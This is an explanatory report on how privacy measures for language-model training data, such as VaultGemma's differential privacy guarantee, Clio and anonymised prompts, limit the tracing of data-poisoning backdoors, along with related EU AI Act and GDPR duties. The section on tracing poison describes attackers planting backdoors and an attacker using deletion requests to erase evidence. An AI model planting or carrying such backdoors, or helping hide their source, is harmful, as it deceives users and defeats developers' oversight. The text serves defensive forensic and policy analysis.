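Google's VaultGemma is a released language model with a published privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The guarantee covers pretraining, not alignment. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can contain several short documents or part of a long one.

The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though most sources appeared fewer than three times. Repeated sequences count as separate privacy units, so if a text fills seven identical sequences, group privacy gives ε = 14 for the whole text. An attacker who plants 250 documents would usually affect many more sequences than the guarantee can usefully limit.

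The developers also filtered the pretraining data for unsafe content and some personal information. Sinha and colleagues detected no memorised text in the finished model, but it performed only about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for a non-private Google model of the same size. A developer who wants an assistant as capable as current ones would probably have to limit private training to the later stages.

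Anthropic's Clio, which summarises how people use Claude, takes a less formal approach. According to Liu and colleagues, a language model removes private details from each conversation, the system groups the results, and only large groups appear in the output. Another language model checks for remaining private information. Anthropic has used Clio on more than four million conversations, but its designers say that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to such detailed descriptions. Clio also omits small groups, so its summaries would be a poor way to find five attackers.

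For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to remove identifying details from prompts before training. This protects users from the model, but the annotators still see the details. Yu and colleagues found at least a thousand sensitive passages in about 12,000 public chatbot prompts, even though the publishers had tried to remove conversations with identifying information.

None of these documents states an ε for the alignment data of a deployed assistant. A developer who published one would need to say whether the calculation includes filtering and state the privacy unit. Without the unit, outsiders could not tell whether ε = 2 applies to a person, a conversation or a single label.

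### Tracing poison after an incident

Suppose users discover a backdoor six months after a model's release. If the developer still has the raw records and knows which account supplied each one, it can search for the trigger and find the five attackers within minutes, then remove their other records and check which models used them. If the developer deleted the records after 90 days, it can't run that search. Under local DP, the developer never had the true labels, and under secure aggregation it never had individual contributions.

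The trained model cannot fill the gap, because the limits on detecting poison also apply to identifying who supplied it. If contributors act independently, then under a contributor-level guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0, studying the model can raise a 0.5% initial suspicion of a contributor to at most about 1.3%.

Developers can keep some useful evidence without keeping the text. If the data arrives in batches, they can save a copy of the model after training on each one. With ten batches of 100 contributors each, the developer could test the trigger on each copy and find the batch after which the backdoor first appeared. If the attackers all belonged to one batch, this would narrow the search to 100 people. The result would be only a clue, because clean training can weaken a backdoor and poison can accumulate slowly.

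Keeping each account's score on the staff-written questions and the filter version that accepted its data would also help. These records are much smaller than the original text, but they are still personal data.

The developer could also store a fingerprint of each record, computed with a secret key. If a poisoned record later turns up elsewhere, the developer can check whether it was in the training data and which account sent it. The fingerprint matches only exact copies, so changing even a comma prevents a match. It also does little to hide a preference label from anyone who has the key, because they can try both possible labels.

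Full retention also creates a security risk, since a large archive of private conversations is attractive to thieves. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the raw data in a restricted archive through training and an initial period of use, then reduce it to the smaller records. The right period depends on how long backdoors usually remain undiscovered, which is hard to know because some may never be found. An attacker could also submit poisoned data, wait until training ends, and then use data-protection law to ask the developer to delete the evidence.

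### Duties under European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

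A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity. This duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but does not explicitly cover data poisoning.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires developers to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary, and protect it. Neither the GDPR nor the EU AI Act requires differential privacy, and Article 15 of the AI Act does not require a person to read every record. A developer could comply with both laws by running automatic checks first, restricting access to flagged records, and writing down why each retention period is necessary.

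The conflict is sharper when somebody asks for deletion. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal obligations and the defence of legal claims. A developer who already suspects an account of poisoning can plausibly justify keeping its records, but it would be much harder to justify keeping everybody's records indefinitely in case some are poisoned.

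The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. That documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the provider cleaned it, but it need not contain the data. An investigator in 2035 could learn from it which filters the provider used, but not which contributor's poisoned data got past them.
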